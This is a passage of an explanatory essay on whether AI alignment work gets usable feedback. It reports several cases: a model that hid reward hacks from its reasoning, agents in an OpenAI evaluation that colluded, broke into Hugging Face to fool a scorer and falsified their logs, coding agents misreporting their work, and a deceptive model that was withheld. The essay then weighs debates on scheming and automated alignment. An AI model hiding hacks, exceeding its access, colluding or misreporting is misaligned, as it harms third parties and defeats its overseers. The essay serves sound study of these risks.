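| Signs of reward hacking in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

The model's solutions showed that it was probably taking more shortcuts than before, even though its reasoning mentioned them less than half as often. A developer who read only the reasoning might have thought that the penalty was working. If the number of hacks rose in line with the signs of them, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of silent hacks roughly quadrupled, from 11 to about 46.

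Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty could no longer act on the reasoning, and the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to mention its hacks less, although both were single runs, and Google says that the penalised one was small and not part of any product. Google could tell that the model was hacking without mentioning it only because the hacks left signs in the solutions. On a task where the finished work looks the same with or without hacking, Google would have seen only the drop in mentions.

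Dragan and Popa give the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. But a model may be able to control its reasoning even without such a penalty. Cheng notes that an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is unusually good at controlling its reasoning, and that nobody knew this at its release because the test for it did not yet exist.

### Agents that found one another

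In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into computer systems. It used ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into software through a specified weakness and bring back a piece of data as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone, without internet access. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages through a shared internal service, and about 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model that the company never meant to release did most of the damage.

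The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how OpenAI's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Soon after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, The Decoder reported the obvious explanation, that the agents wanted to steal the answers. OpenAI then let three outside researchers, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, examine the agents' messages and reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But the agents believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. It made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

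The tasks themselves contributed to the trouble. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some were impossible because of flaws that the benchmark's designers had not noticed. These 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. A person given an impossible task would probably have complained to whoever set it, but OpenAI says that its agents rarely gave up and that some tried increasingly risky methods as they spent more effort.

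The agents also cooperated in ways that did not improve their own scores. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own task but would give the others useful information. Many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and unethical, but joined in to help their peers. Of 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent took part, some perhaps only briefly. Others refused, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical".

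Agents also tampered with the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined. All the cases they saw were small tests, and the entries were meant to deceive the scorer rather than people. But investigators depend on the same records, and more skilful tampering would have been harder to find, so the team could not rule out having missed some.

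OpenAI traced part of this behaviour to training. During one run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed their surroundings and communicated without permission, and the training sometimes rewarded the probing. Models in Anthropic's laboratory experiments had likewise carried habits learned from reward hacking into other situations.

### Seven weeks of warning signs

OpenAI's staff saw some of this behaviour long before the attack.

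| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a note asking other agents for a file |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices messages between agents and forbidden internet access |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity causes an outage, and the security team begins repairs |
| 8 July | With evaluations running again, agents rebuild their message board |
| 10–13 July | Agents obtain Hugging Face credentials and break into its systems |
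| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly reports a break-in |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an alert in June did not stop the evaluation. Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also got into other companies' systems.

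The security team that dealt with the outage cleared the message board without understanding what it was, because the leaders of the response did not know what their colleagues had seen in May. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone was afraid to pass the information on. The company attributes the failure to weak procedures for escalating concerns, and it has since set clearer rules about who must respond and who can stop a run.

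OpenAI also had automatic monitors that read models' reasoning, but it had not switched them on for these evaluations. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident, so their success on that incident is weak evidence of how they would do on an unfamiliar one.

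The agents ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products have. In a later test, the company found that the setup it uses for ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. The incident is therefore better evidence of the risks of internal testing than of the risks customers would have faced.

OpenAI isolated the research model, delayed its main training runs and now requires monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in training or evaluation. It expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. These measures can limit the next incident, but they cannot make secret again the private evaluation data that some of the agents copied from Hugging Face into a public collection.

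The outside investigation had limits too. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, which were so long that AI agents did much of the reading. The researchers describe these agents as often unreliable. The researchers could not run the research model themselves. The agreed scope excluded how well the safeguards had worked, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published account, though the researchers say its deletions did not affect their conclusions. They took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models. They also admit that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions. They stand by their findings, but their account shows that investigators who depend on a company's goodwill can feel pressure to soften bad news.

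### What developers object to in coding sessions

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 recorded sessions of everyday work with AI coding agents on 1,639 software projects. They used an AI model to find episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to its actions. A second check discarded nearly half of these, leaving 16,118. Two experts reviewed a sample of 200 and judged 93 per cent genuine.

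The agent most often broke an explicit instruction, which happened in 38 per cent of episodes. One developer asked for a minimal change to a single database column and got a full migration procedure. In 27 per cent the agent misread what the developer wanted, often because the request was vague, and in 23 per cent it misreported its own work, for example by calling an unfinished task complete. An episode could fall into more than one category. About 90 per cent of episodes led to extra work and lost trust rather than irreversible damage, although the AI judge agreed with the experts on severity only 64 per cent of the time.

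Only 9.33 per cent of episodes, or about 1,500, showed how the problem was resolved, and in 91.49 per cent of those the developer had to object explicitly. In the episodes that showed no resolution, the developer may have fixed the code by hand, given up or moved on.

The 91 per cent figure also depends on how Tang and colleagues chose their episodes. They counted a problem only if the developer reacted to it in the conversation, so they left out mistakes that an agent noticed and corrected before anyone complained. The study therefore shows that agents seldom recover without help once a developer has objected, but not how often agents need correcting.

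Session logs also miss what developers do elsewhere. Someone who dislikes a piece of code can delete it without commenting. Tang and colleagues cite an earlier study of 6,000 sessions in which only 44 per cent of the code that agents wrote survived into the finished version, which suggests that people reject or rewrite much of it. The logs also omit faults that nobody noticed. If an agent falsely says that it has tested its work, a developer who believes the claim has no reason to object.

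This makes the study's trend over time hard to interpret. Developers' objections became less frequent, which may mean that agents improved or that developers came to trust them and read less of what they wrote. Among the remaining episodes, a growing share involved agents misreporting their work, the kind of failure most likely to hide others. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to inspect a random sample of the code developers accepted, including code nobody had complained about.

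### A release that OpenAI withheld

A bad test result did stop a release in September 2026, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) quotes OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, saying the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

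In April 2025 OpenAI treated problems of this sort as something to track rather than a reason to block a release. It later withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of a test, accepting a commercial cost before the public had used the model. In November it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. A better result from the successor would mean less if OpenAI had trained it against the same tests.

OpenAI has also published accounts of its failures. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) counts 19 cases of misbehaving agents that the company had described by 16 October, most from May or June. Other developers can learn from such accounts without repeating the mistakes, as cryptographers learn from published attacks. But the accounts can come late. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian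 health data portal in June and that the Australian government did not hear of it until September.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), all three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was part of his job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

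These statements do not show who is right. A company that develops dangerous capabilities has good reasons to control sensitive information, and an employee can break a reasonable rule while trying to make people safer. But a company could also use a confidentiality rule to get rid of someone who reports unwelcome news, and an outsider would see much the same announcement in either case.

The effect on other employees does not depend entirely on OpenAI's motives. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. A researcher who does not know exactly which rule her colleagues broke may decide to tell outside evaluators less, even if OpenAI would have welcomed what she had to say. Soviet agronomists with disappointing figures for vernalized wheat made a similar calculation in far greater danger. Korbak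 and his colleagues lost their jobs, but they could dispute the decision in public, and the press reported their side.

If other researchers did become more cautious, OpenAI's managers would struggle to find out, because people who are afraid to raise concerns are also unlikely to say so. Fewer internal complaints could mean fewer problems or less willingness to mention them.

### Access for outsiders

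Outside evaluators can report bad news without risking a job at the company. But most have tested models only through an external connection, so they could see how a model answered but not whether the company's monitors were running or who read the alerts. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving independent evaluators the same access to systems, staff and documents as employees who do similar work, usually in the company's offices. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

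AI companies have tried this on a small scale. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks probing some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. The employee found several weaknesses that the company had not known about, so this feedback came before an accident. The second trial was the investigation at OpenAI. The heads of both companies have since committed to embedded assessments, and a notice on Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) announces a pilot towards such work with OpenAI.

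Charnock and colleagues want the assessments to run continuously, with a detailed public report at least every three months. A company could delete sensitive information but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and evaluators would say whether any deletion affected their conclusions. Serious concerns that the company failed to resolve would go to its board or another oversight body. These terms would address several of the limits that Wijk and colleagues worked under. But outside access has so far been voluntary, so evaluators who hope to be invited back still have a reason to soften their criticism.

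### What the law requires

Some laws now require companies to report incidents or hire outside auditors. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the main American ones, which apply to large developers of the most advanced models:

- *California's SB 53*, in force since January 2026, requires companies to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers.
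- *New York's RAISE Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million.
- *Illinois's SB 315* takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it requires a yearly independent audit of whether the company is complying with the law, the first such requirement in any American state.

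Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must have qualified independent evaluators test their models. The Next Web notes that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack.

An audit can show whether a company follows its published framework, but the framework may omit the failure that matters, as OpenAI's release process omitted sycophancy in 2025. A reporting deadline has a similar weakness, because someone must first recognise that an incident has happened. By late May 2026, an OpenAI team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the company did not understand what they had been doing until 20 July.

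## The dispute over whether alignment has usable feedback

OpenAI took weeks to understand what its agents were doing in the summer of 2026, but once it did, it changed its procedures. Some researchers expect developers to keep learning from mistakes like this until AI systems are far more capable than people. Others think the most serious failures will give no warning, or will come too late for anyone to correct them. Both camps include people who build and test the models. The two camps largely agree about how current models behave, but disagree about how much that behavior reveals about later models.

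### How trial and error can fail

In most engineering, people build something, see what goes wrong and change the design. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (Wentworth, 2022) starts from the premise that if this process works for AI, humanity will probably survive. Disasters would then come mostly from cases where it fails, so John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, wants his colleagues to focus on those. His argument gives little indication of how likely such cases are.

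Wentworth describes several ways the cycle can break. One is that a problem may be hidden. For example, a software executive pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on his dashboard, so they write programs that fail silently, and his customers are no better off. Wentworth thinks training a model on human approval has a similar effect, because it removes the faults that people notice and leaves the rest.

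Or nobody may think to ask about it. In another of his examples, someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator for his garage. The generator works perfectly, and he publishes the plans. He never asked whether it could easily be turned into a bomb, so the AI never mentioned it.

Some problems are also slow to appear. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and Wentworth says that only decades of large-scale use could have revealed the damage it did to people. But workers making the additive died in 1924, and public-health specialists soon warned about lead in exhaust fumes. Companies kept selling it, and the early warnings were easier to dismiss because the harm appeared slowly and was therefore hard to prove.

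### The argument that the decisive test comes once

Eliezer Yudkowsky has long argued that people will have to align a sufficiently powerful AI correctly on the first attempt that matters, because a failure could leave nobody able to try again. Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains the reasoning with a story in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (Soares, 2023). A country is thinking of making a man named Bob its dictator, so it first makes him pretend dictator of his town and watches how he behaves. He behaves well, but the townspeople can still overpower him and he has no army, so his conduct is weak evidence of what he would do with real power.

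A developer testing an AI has the same difficulty. While the AI is too weak to seize power, she can observe only how it behaves without that option. She could try to convince it that it can seize power, but she would need a good theory of how it thinks to know whether the deception was realistic enough. Soares expects a new theory to fail when people first rely on it in unfamiliar conditions. Newton's mechanics accurately predicted the motions of the planets for two centuries, but would give the wrong answer for a spacecraft travelling near the speed of light.

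The Saturn V worked on its first full attempt, but its engineers had a reliable theory of rocket flight. Soares complains that AI developers have no comparable theory of the systems they train.

One reader answered Soares with the history of the Wright brothers, who built gliders before they knew how to steer an aeroplane. They discovered that much of the published aerodynamics was wrong, collected their own measurements, and solved control once they had a glider good enough to practise on. AI researchers may likewise need capable models to learn how to control them. But the Wrights could survive most of their crashes, and Soares doubts that people could survive comparable failures with AI.

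Bob could also be promoted in stages, first to mayor of a town and then to governor of a province, with people watching him at each stage. AI companies are giving their systems more freedom in roughly this way, and the attack on Hugging Face was a failure that people could learn from and that was far from decisive. Many of the agents recognised that the attack was wrong and joined in anyway, which no one could have learned from a model that was unable to attack anything. But a gradual approach helps only if each failure is visible and limited, and if Bob were patient, he would behave well until his last promotion.

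### How honest research could give false confidence

AI agents already do some alignment research, and companies hope they will do much more. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), by four researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, examines how this could go wrong. In the plan it discusses, AI agents study how to make the next generation of agents safe. People and agents then combine the results into a safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new generation is *scheming*, or covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the risk looks low enough, the company puts the new agents to work, and they help assess their successors.

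Mistakes could build up along such a chain. If each assessment had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly approving a scheming generation, the chance of getting through ten generations without such a mistake would be 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60 per cent. Bowkis and colleagues leave out the possibility of sabotage by the agents because they want to show that the plan could fail even if every agent doing the research is free of hidden aims.

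Their argument depends on hard-to-supervise tasks, where human judgement is systematically flawed. People can reliably recognise a bus in a picture without being able to say exactly what makes it one, so a lack of clear criteria does not by itself make a task hard to supervise. Judging what a set of experiments implies about a future AI is much harder. The developer wants to know whether the AI would do serious harm if it had the chance, but she cannot safely give it that chance. She has to rely on proxies, such as honesty tests, signs in the model's internal workings and experiments on weaker models, and decide how much they prove.

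Scientific fields have made bad judgements of this kind. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the ether, a medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought must carry light. Physicists gave it up after an experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory of relativity in 1905. They corrected the error because they kept testing their claims. In alignment, though, a company might release a dangerous system before anyone found the error in the system's safety assessment.

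Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents' mistakes to be harder to find than those of human researchers. Training on human approval leaves errors concentrated where reviewers are weakest. Agents also make mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make or look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents can produce more research than people have time to read carefully, and some of it may eventually use arguments that people cannot follow. If agents also invent the metrics that later research optimizes, a flaw in one metric will affect all the work that relies on it.

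Models do produce misleading work when a task is too hard for them. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 per cent of samples. But these figures don't measure whether reviewers would miss the errors, and the paper accepts that people can easily catch many such errors today.

### Ten papers that share an assumption

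A safety assessment can be badly wrong even if each piece of research in it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each with evidence that the next AI is not scheming. Ten independent reasons for confidence would be reassuring, but the papers might all assume the same theory of how models acquire their character, in which case they would all fail if that theory were false.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a developer begins by thinking it equally likely that the AI is safe and that it is scheming. Each paper reports a result that is twice as likely if the AI is safe. If the papers are independent, each one doubles the odds of safety, and ten of them raise the odds to 1,024 to 1. Now suppose that all the papers rely on one assumption, which has a 10 per cent chance of being false, and that if it is false, a scheming AI produces the same reassuring results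 as a safe one. By Bayes' rule, n papers multiply the odds of safety by

1 / (0.9 / 2<sup>n</sup> + 0.1)

| Papers | Chance of scheming if the papers are independent | Chance of scheming if they share the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 35% |
| 3 | 11% | 18% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| 100 | practically zero | 9.1% |

A developer who treats ten such papers as independent will underestimate the risk more than ninetyfold. Another ninety papers of the same kind would barely reduce the risk. Funding one study of the assumption itself would help much more. If that study cut the chance that the assumption is false from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the chance of scheming, given the original ten papers, would fall to about 1.1 per cent.

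She can do this only if she knows what the assumption is. Some shared assumptions are obvious, as when two papers use the same technique, but others are so familiar that nobody states them. Shared assumptions can also become false without warning. If a new AI learned to influence its own training, every paper that relied on this being impossible would stop being good evidence at the same time.

Human experts also share assumptions, as Edinburgh's doctors once did about bleeding. Bowkis and colleagues think the problem will be worse among AI systems that do research, because many of them may be copies of one model, with the same training and weights. That is plausible, but they support it only with argument and don't measure how much worse the problem would be.

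Training agents to make these judgements well is also difficult, because human approval is an unreliable guide to whether they have. A company could train them on related tasks that people can check and hope the skill transfers, but it would struggle to tell whether it had. Or it could use *scalable oversight*, methods that help people judge work they could not judge alone. In one such method, debate, two AIs argue and a person decides the point that would settle the argument, but some of those points will still be hard to judge. Current methods also offer no good way to combine many uncertain answers that may all be wrong for the same reason.

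Großmann (2026), in *AI alignment is neither solvable nor sufficient*, cites proofs that no finite set of observations can generally certify an AI's alignment across an unlimited range of situations. These are worst-case results, as he acknowledges, and they leave room for guarantees about narrow tasks. Observations can also be useful without certifying alignment, just as doctors learn a lot from drug trials that can't certify a drug is safe for every future patient. Certainty matters more, however, if a single failure could be a catastrophe.

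### The case that the feedback is good enough

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks researchers have "a real shot" at automating alignment research safely. His *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) divides research by how people can check it. Some work aims to improve a number, such as a test score. Much more is ordinary science, where people check claims by experiment or proof, and he thinks this includes a large part of alignment research. He calls the rest conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking about it, as they do with philosophy. He admits that humanity's record with conceptual research is much weaker.

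Carlsmith's plan is to automate the checkable research first. Large numbers of AIs could then run experiments on how to detect scheming, read a model's internal workings and supervise the research that is hard to check. Developers would only need to build an AI that does alignment research safely and at least as well as the best human experts, and that AI could then help them align a superintelligence. Carlsmith argues that building such an AI cannot be harder than aligning a superintelligence, and he expects it to be much easier. Companies also have a commercial reason to solve some of the same problems, because they want to automate other sciences.

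He lists several ways the plan could fail, including that a scheming AI might hold back its best ideas and that a company might not allow enough time or money for the work. The line between checkable and conceptual research may also be less clear than the plan requires. A person can usually confirm a flaw that an AI points out in an experiment, but if the AI reports finding no flaws, the person cannot easily tell whether there were any.

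In early 2025, Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote a memo to his colleagues because he was worried about new models, several of which had cheated on tests or deceived people. In *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026), published in January, he says that the memo "didn't age well". His main evidence is measurements from automated audits, of the kind that Chen and colleagues ran with Petri. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, did much better than the Claude models released that May, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, did better again. After Anthropic added some training data aimed at stopping models from harming people to protect themselves or their goals, that behaviour fell almost to zero.

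These audits are proxies, and Anthropic used them to guide its training, so some of the improvement may be specific to the audits. Anthropic did look for one likely source of error, and it found and removed training data that was making Opus 4.5 better at recognising tests. The final model recognised tests much less often and also behaved much better. If it had been behaving well only because it knew it was being watched, its behaviour should have got worse. Leike says he cannot speak for other companies' models. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face six months after he wrote, so the improvement he saw at Anthropic did not extend to every system in the industry.

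Leike's title is also accurate. He says developers are still working "on easy mode" because they can read and understand what their models produce. His team spent much of 2025 on hard tasks without clear criteria and made little progress. He is still hopeful because, like Carlsmith, he thinks people need only build an AI researcher about as good as themselves, whose work they could still follow. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes both him and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who thinks international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce the existential risk from misaligned AI to 7 per cent. This is Greenblatt's personal estimate, and it is low only compared with the risk he expects if people try less hard.

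One reader told Leike that he had underestimated the problem of judgement. An AI that writes a research program makes dozens of small decisions about what to plot and which patterns deserve attention. People can't check all of them, and if the AI researchers are all copies of the same model, they may all make the same poor decisions. Scientists normally catch one another's errors partly because different groups make different ones.

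*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Barak, 2026) also reports progress. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, sketches his impressions as graphs, which he calls fake because they do not plot data. He says more capable models have also been more aligned on several measures, including how well they follow the written specification of their behaviour. But he thinks the improvement has not kept up with the stakes. If a new model misbehaves half as often on each task, but people trust it with five times as many tasks, it will misbehave two and a half times as often in total, and the tasks may be more important.

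### What evidence could settle

Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, agrees with parts of both cases. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* he calls most current language models "pretty well aligned". He says the choice between Claude 3 Opus and an ordinary person would be close if he judged them by what each would want after ideal reflection. But he expects the hard part to come with systems whose work people can no longer judge for themselves, so he does not take current models' good behaviour as a sign that the problem is nearly solved.

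Leike reaches a different conclusion from Bowkis and colleagues, but they agree that people can supervise today's models because they understand what the models do, and that nobody knows how to supervise much more capable ones. They mainly disagree about whether lessons from weaker models will carry over, and some of this can be tested. Chen and colleagues, for example, found that some training methods still worked on larger models. Before each new generation of models, researchers could write down which methods they expect to keep working and which failures they expect to see. Repeated accurate predictions would support the view that lessons carry over, and repeated surprises would count against it even if developers fixed every problem.

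Such a record can extend only as far as people can still judge the results. To learn about the next stage, researchers have to imitate it, and Bowkis and colleagues suggest several ways to do so:

- Give non-experts a task that only experts can judge, let them use AI help, and compare their verdicts with the experts'.
- Ask AI agents to work on research problems that people have recently solved but that are too new to appear in the agents' training data.
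- Have one team use an AI to hide errors in a collection of papers, and count how many a second team finds.

The last experiment would test the claim that human reviewers miss AI errors. If reviewers found nearly all the planted errors, and kept finding them as the agents improved, the pessimistic case would be much weaker. People could also measure the correlation between AI errors, which the paper does not do, by comparing how often different AI agents make the same mistake with how often different human researchers do. None of these experiments can show how an AI would behave with a real opportunity to take power. Good results from all of them would not refute Soares's argument, though they would give less reason to expect the outcome he warns about.

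### Whether safety researchers sped up the danger

Alignment researchers also need feedback about the effects of their own work. In 2023 Soares predicted that most research on how to control AI would also make it more capable, and probably sooner. *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026) argues that alignment researchers had played a major part in advancing AI over the previous decade. Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, includes himself in this criticism. He calls the tendency to produce the opposite of one's stated goals *pessimization*.

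His leading example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model according to people's judgements of its answers. Paul Christiano and others at OpenAI developed it as a step towards supervising AI systems more capable than people. It also made language models far more pleasant to use. OpenAI trained ChatGPT this way and released it in November 2022, and its success drew many billions of dollars into AI. Ngo reports that ChatGPT grew out of a project called WebGPT, which let a model look things up online. Several safety-minded researchers had joined that project, partly on the argument that a model that could check facts would be more honest.

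He finds a similar pattern elsewhere. Geoffrey Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, helped start its first large language model in 2020, and then led development of a chatbot trained on human feedback. Anthropic's first paper described building a general-purpose assistant as a way to study alignment. People at each company could say that someone else would build these systems if they did not. But the most likely alternative builder was often another group of researchers worried about AI, who could make the same argument.

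Ngo argues that researchers accepted weak arguments for work they already wanted to do, and that others in the field were too reluctant to say so. He does not claim to know that faster progress has been bad for the world. Unlike Lysenko's critics, those who held back had no reason to fear arrest, but Ngo thinks the wish to stay close to money, prestige and power was enough to discourage them. He recalls voting down an article critical of AI companies because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI.

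Christiano has defended the work on human feedback, and Ngo quotes two of his arguments. One is that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it to imitate examples of good conversations. The other is that if safety researchers had held back, people would have underestimated AI for longer, leaving an *overhang*, a stock of easy improvements that nobody had yet made. Progress would then have been faster and more abrupt once people noticed. Christiano preferred that the largest training runs already cost $10 billion, rather than $1 billion, when AI became transformative, because that would leave less room for a sudden jump in spending.

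Ngo cites an OpenAI experiment against the first argument. People preferred answers from a small model trained on human feedback to answers from a model more than a hundred times larger that had learned from examples. Beth Barnes, another researcher, pointed out that the small model had been trained to satisfy the same sort of people who then judged it, which probably exaggerated its advantage. Ngo conceded that allowing for this could greatly reduce the difference.

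He finds the second argument too convenient. Researchers have used it to defend faster progress in algorithms, investment and public understanding, each time assuming that something else would hold AI back later. A commenter defended a narrower version, arguing that if AI reaches a given level of ability earlier, the world will have fewer chips at that point, so progress beyond that level should be slower. That could give people more months to study systems that are nearly dangerous, and those may be the most useful months to have. Another commenter doubted that the timing was favourable, because AI may begin to automate its own improvement just as spending on chips is growing fastest.

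Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight, said he would probably have made many of Christiano's choices himself. He would have to rethink his own career if those choices had made the world worse, but he did not think Ngo had shown that they had. He argued that current models could do a lot of damage but mostly don't, that their written reasoning is often readable, and that they help with research that has no simple score. He thought alignment work might deserve some of the credit for this. Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than expected but attributed most of it to luck, and he did not think anyone could reliably make the comparisons needed to weigh the benefits against the harm.

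### Why no comparison can decide it

Settling the matter would require comparing our history with one in which the same researchers stayed away from AI companies. Experimenters can recreate small parts of that other history, for example by training two chatbots today, one with human feedback and one on examples alone, and seeing which people prefer. But they cannot release the second chatbot in 2022 and observe how investors, governments and rival companies respond.

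Even a good estimate of how much these researchers sped up AI would not settle whether they did more good than harm. One commenter put the speedup at two to four years at most. Suppose that each extra year of preparation would have lowered the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, and that the researchers' work has lowered it by three. They would then have reduced the risk by one point overall if they brought dangerous AI forward by two years, but raised it by one point if they brought it forward by four. Nobody has measured any of these quantities, so people who agree about what happened over the past decade can still disagree about whether the result was good.

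The record of those events is also distorted, because restraint is rarely visible. Jan Kulveit, who works with a research group in Prague, wrote that in early 2023 he and his colleagues saw several easy ways to make language models more capable. They published none of them and worked on theory instead. They got almost no credit for this, and the group had trouble keeping staff and finding money. Someone who looks at the field's most prominent members therefore sees mainly people who chose to build things.

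Participants' accounts also need checking. Ngo first wrote that Dario Amodei was unwilling to hold back an influential paper on how models improve with scale. He withdrew the claim after readers produced evidence that OpenAI had delayed the paper for about six months.

If results cannot decide the question, people can still ask whether the researchers reasoned well with what they knew. Großmann notes that courts judge negligence by what someone could have known at the time, and recommends judging whether an AI was aligned in the same way. By that standard, the verdict on the researchers is mixed. A reader reminded Ngo that Yudkowsky, a severe critic of the field, had praised an early OpenAI paper on human feedback, mainly because it measured how its own method broke down when pushed too far. Ngo said this moved him a little towards thinking the work had been a reasonable bet that looks bad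 in hindsight, but he still thinks many people fooled themselves.

Irving, who has since left the companies, co-wrote the UK institute's paper on automated alignment with three other researchers. Ngo quotes him explaining that safety work in the companies both improved safety and sped up AI. Irving thought the arguments for doing this work were correct in many cases, but "found them uneasy to live in day to day".

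Ngo wants researchers to state publicly which beliefs their decisions depend on, and to say so when one of those beliefs turns out to be false or their reasons change. For example, if Amodei had publicly said he intended Anthropic not to push AI forward, his staff and outsiders could have held him to it when the company began to do so. Such statements would not show what would have happened otherwise, but they would make it harder for people to change their reasons later without noticing. Ngo gives Christiano some credit for publishing a retrospective on human feedback, though he finds it defensive, and says that almost none of the field's other most influential figures have written one.
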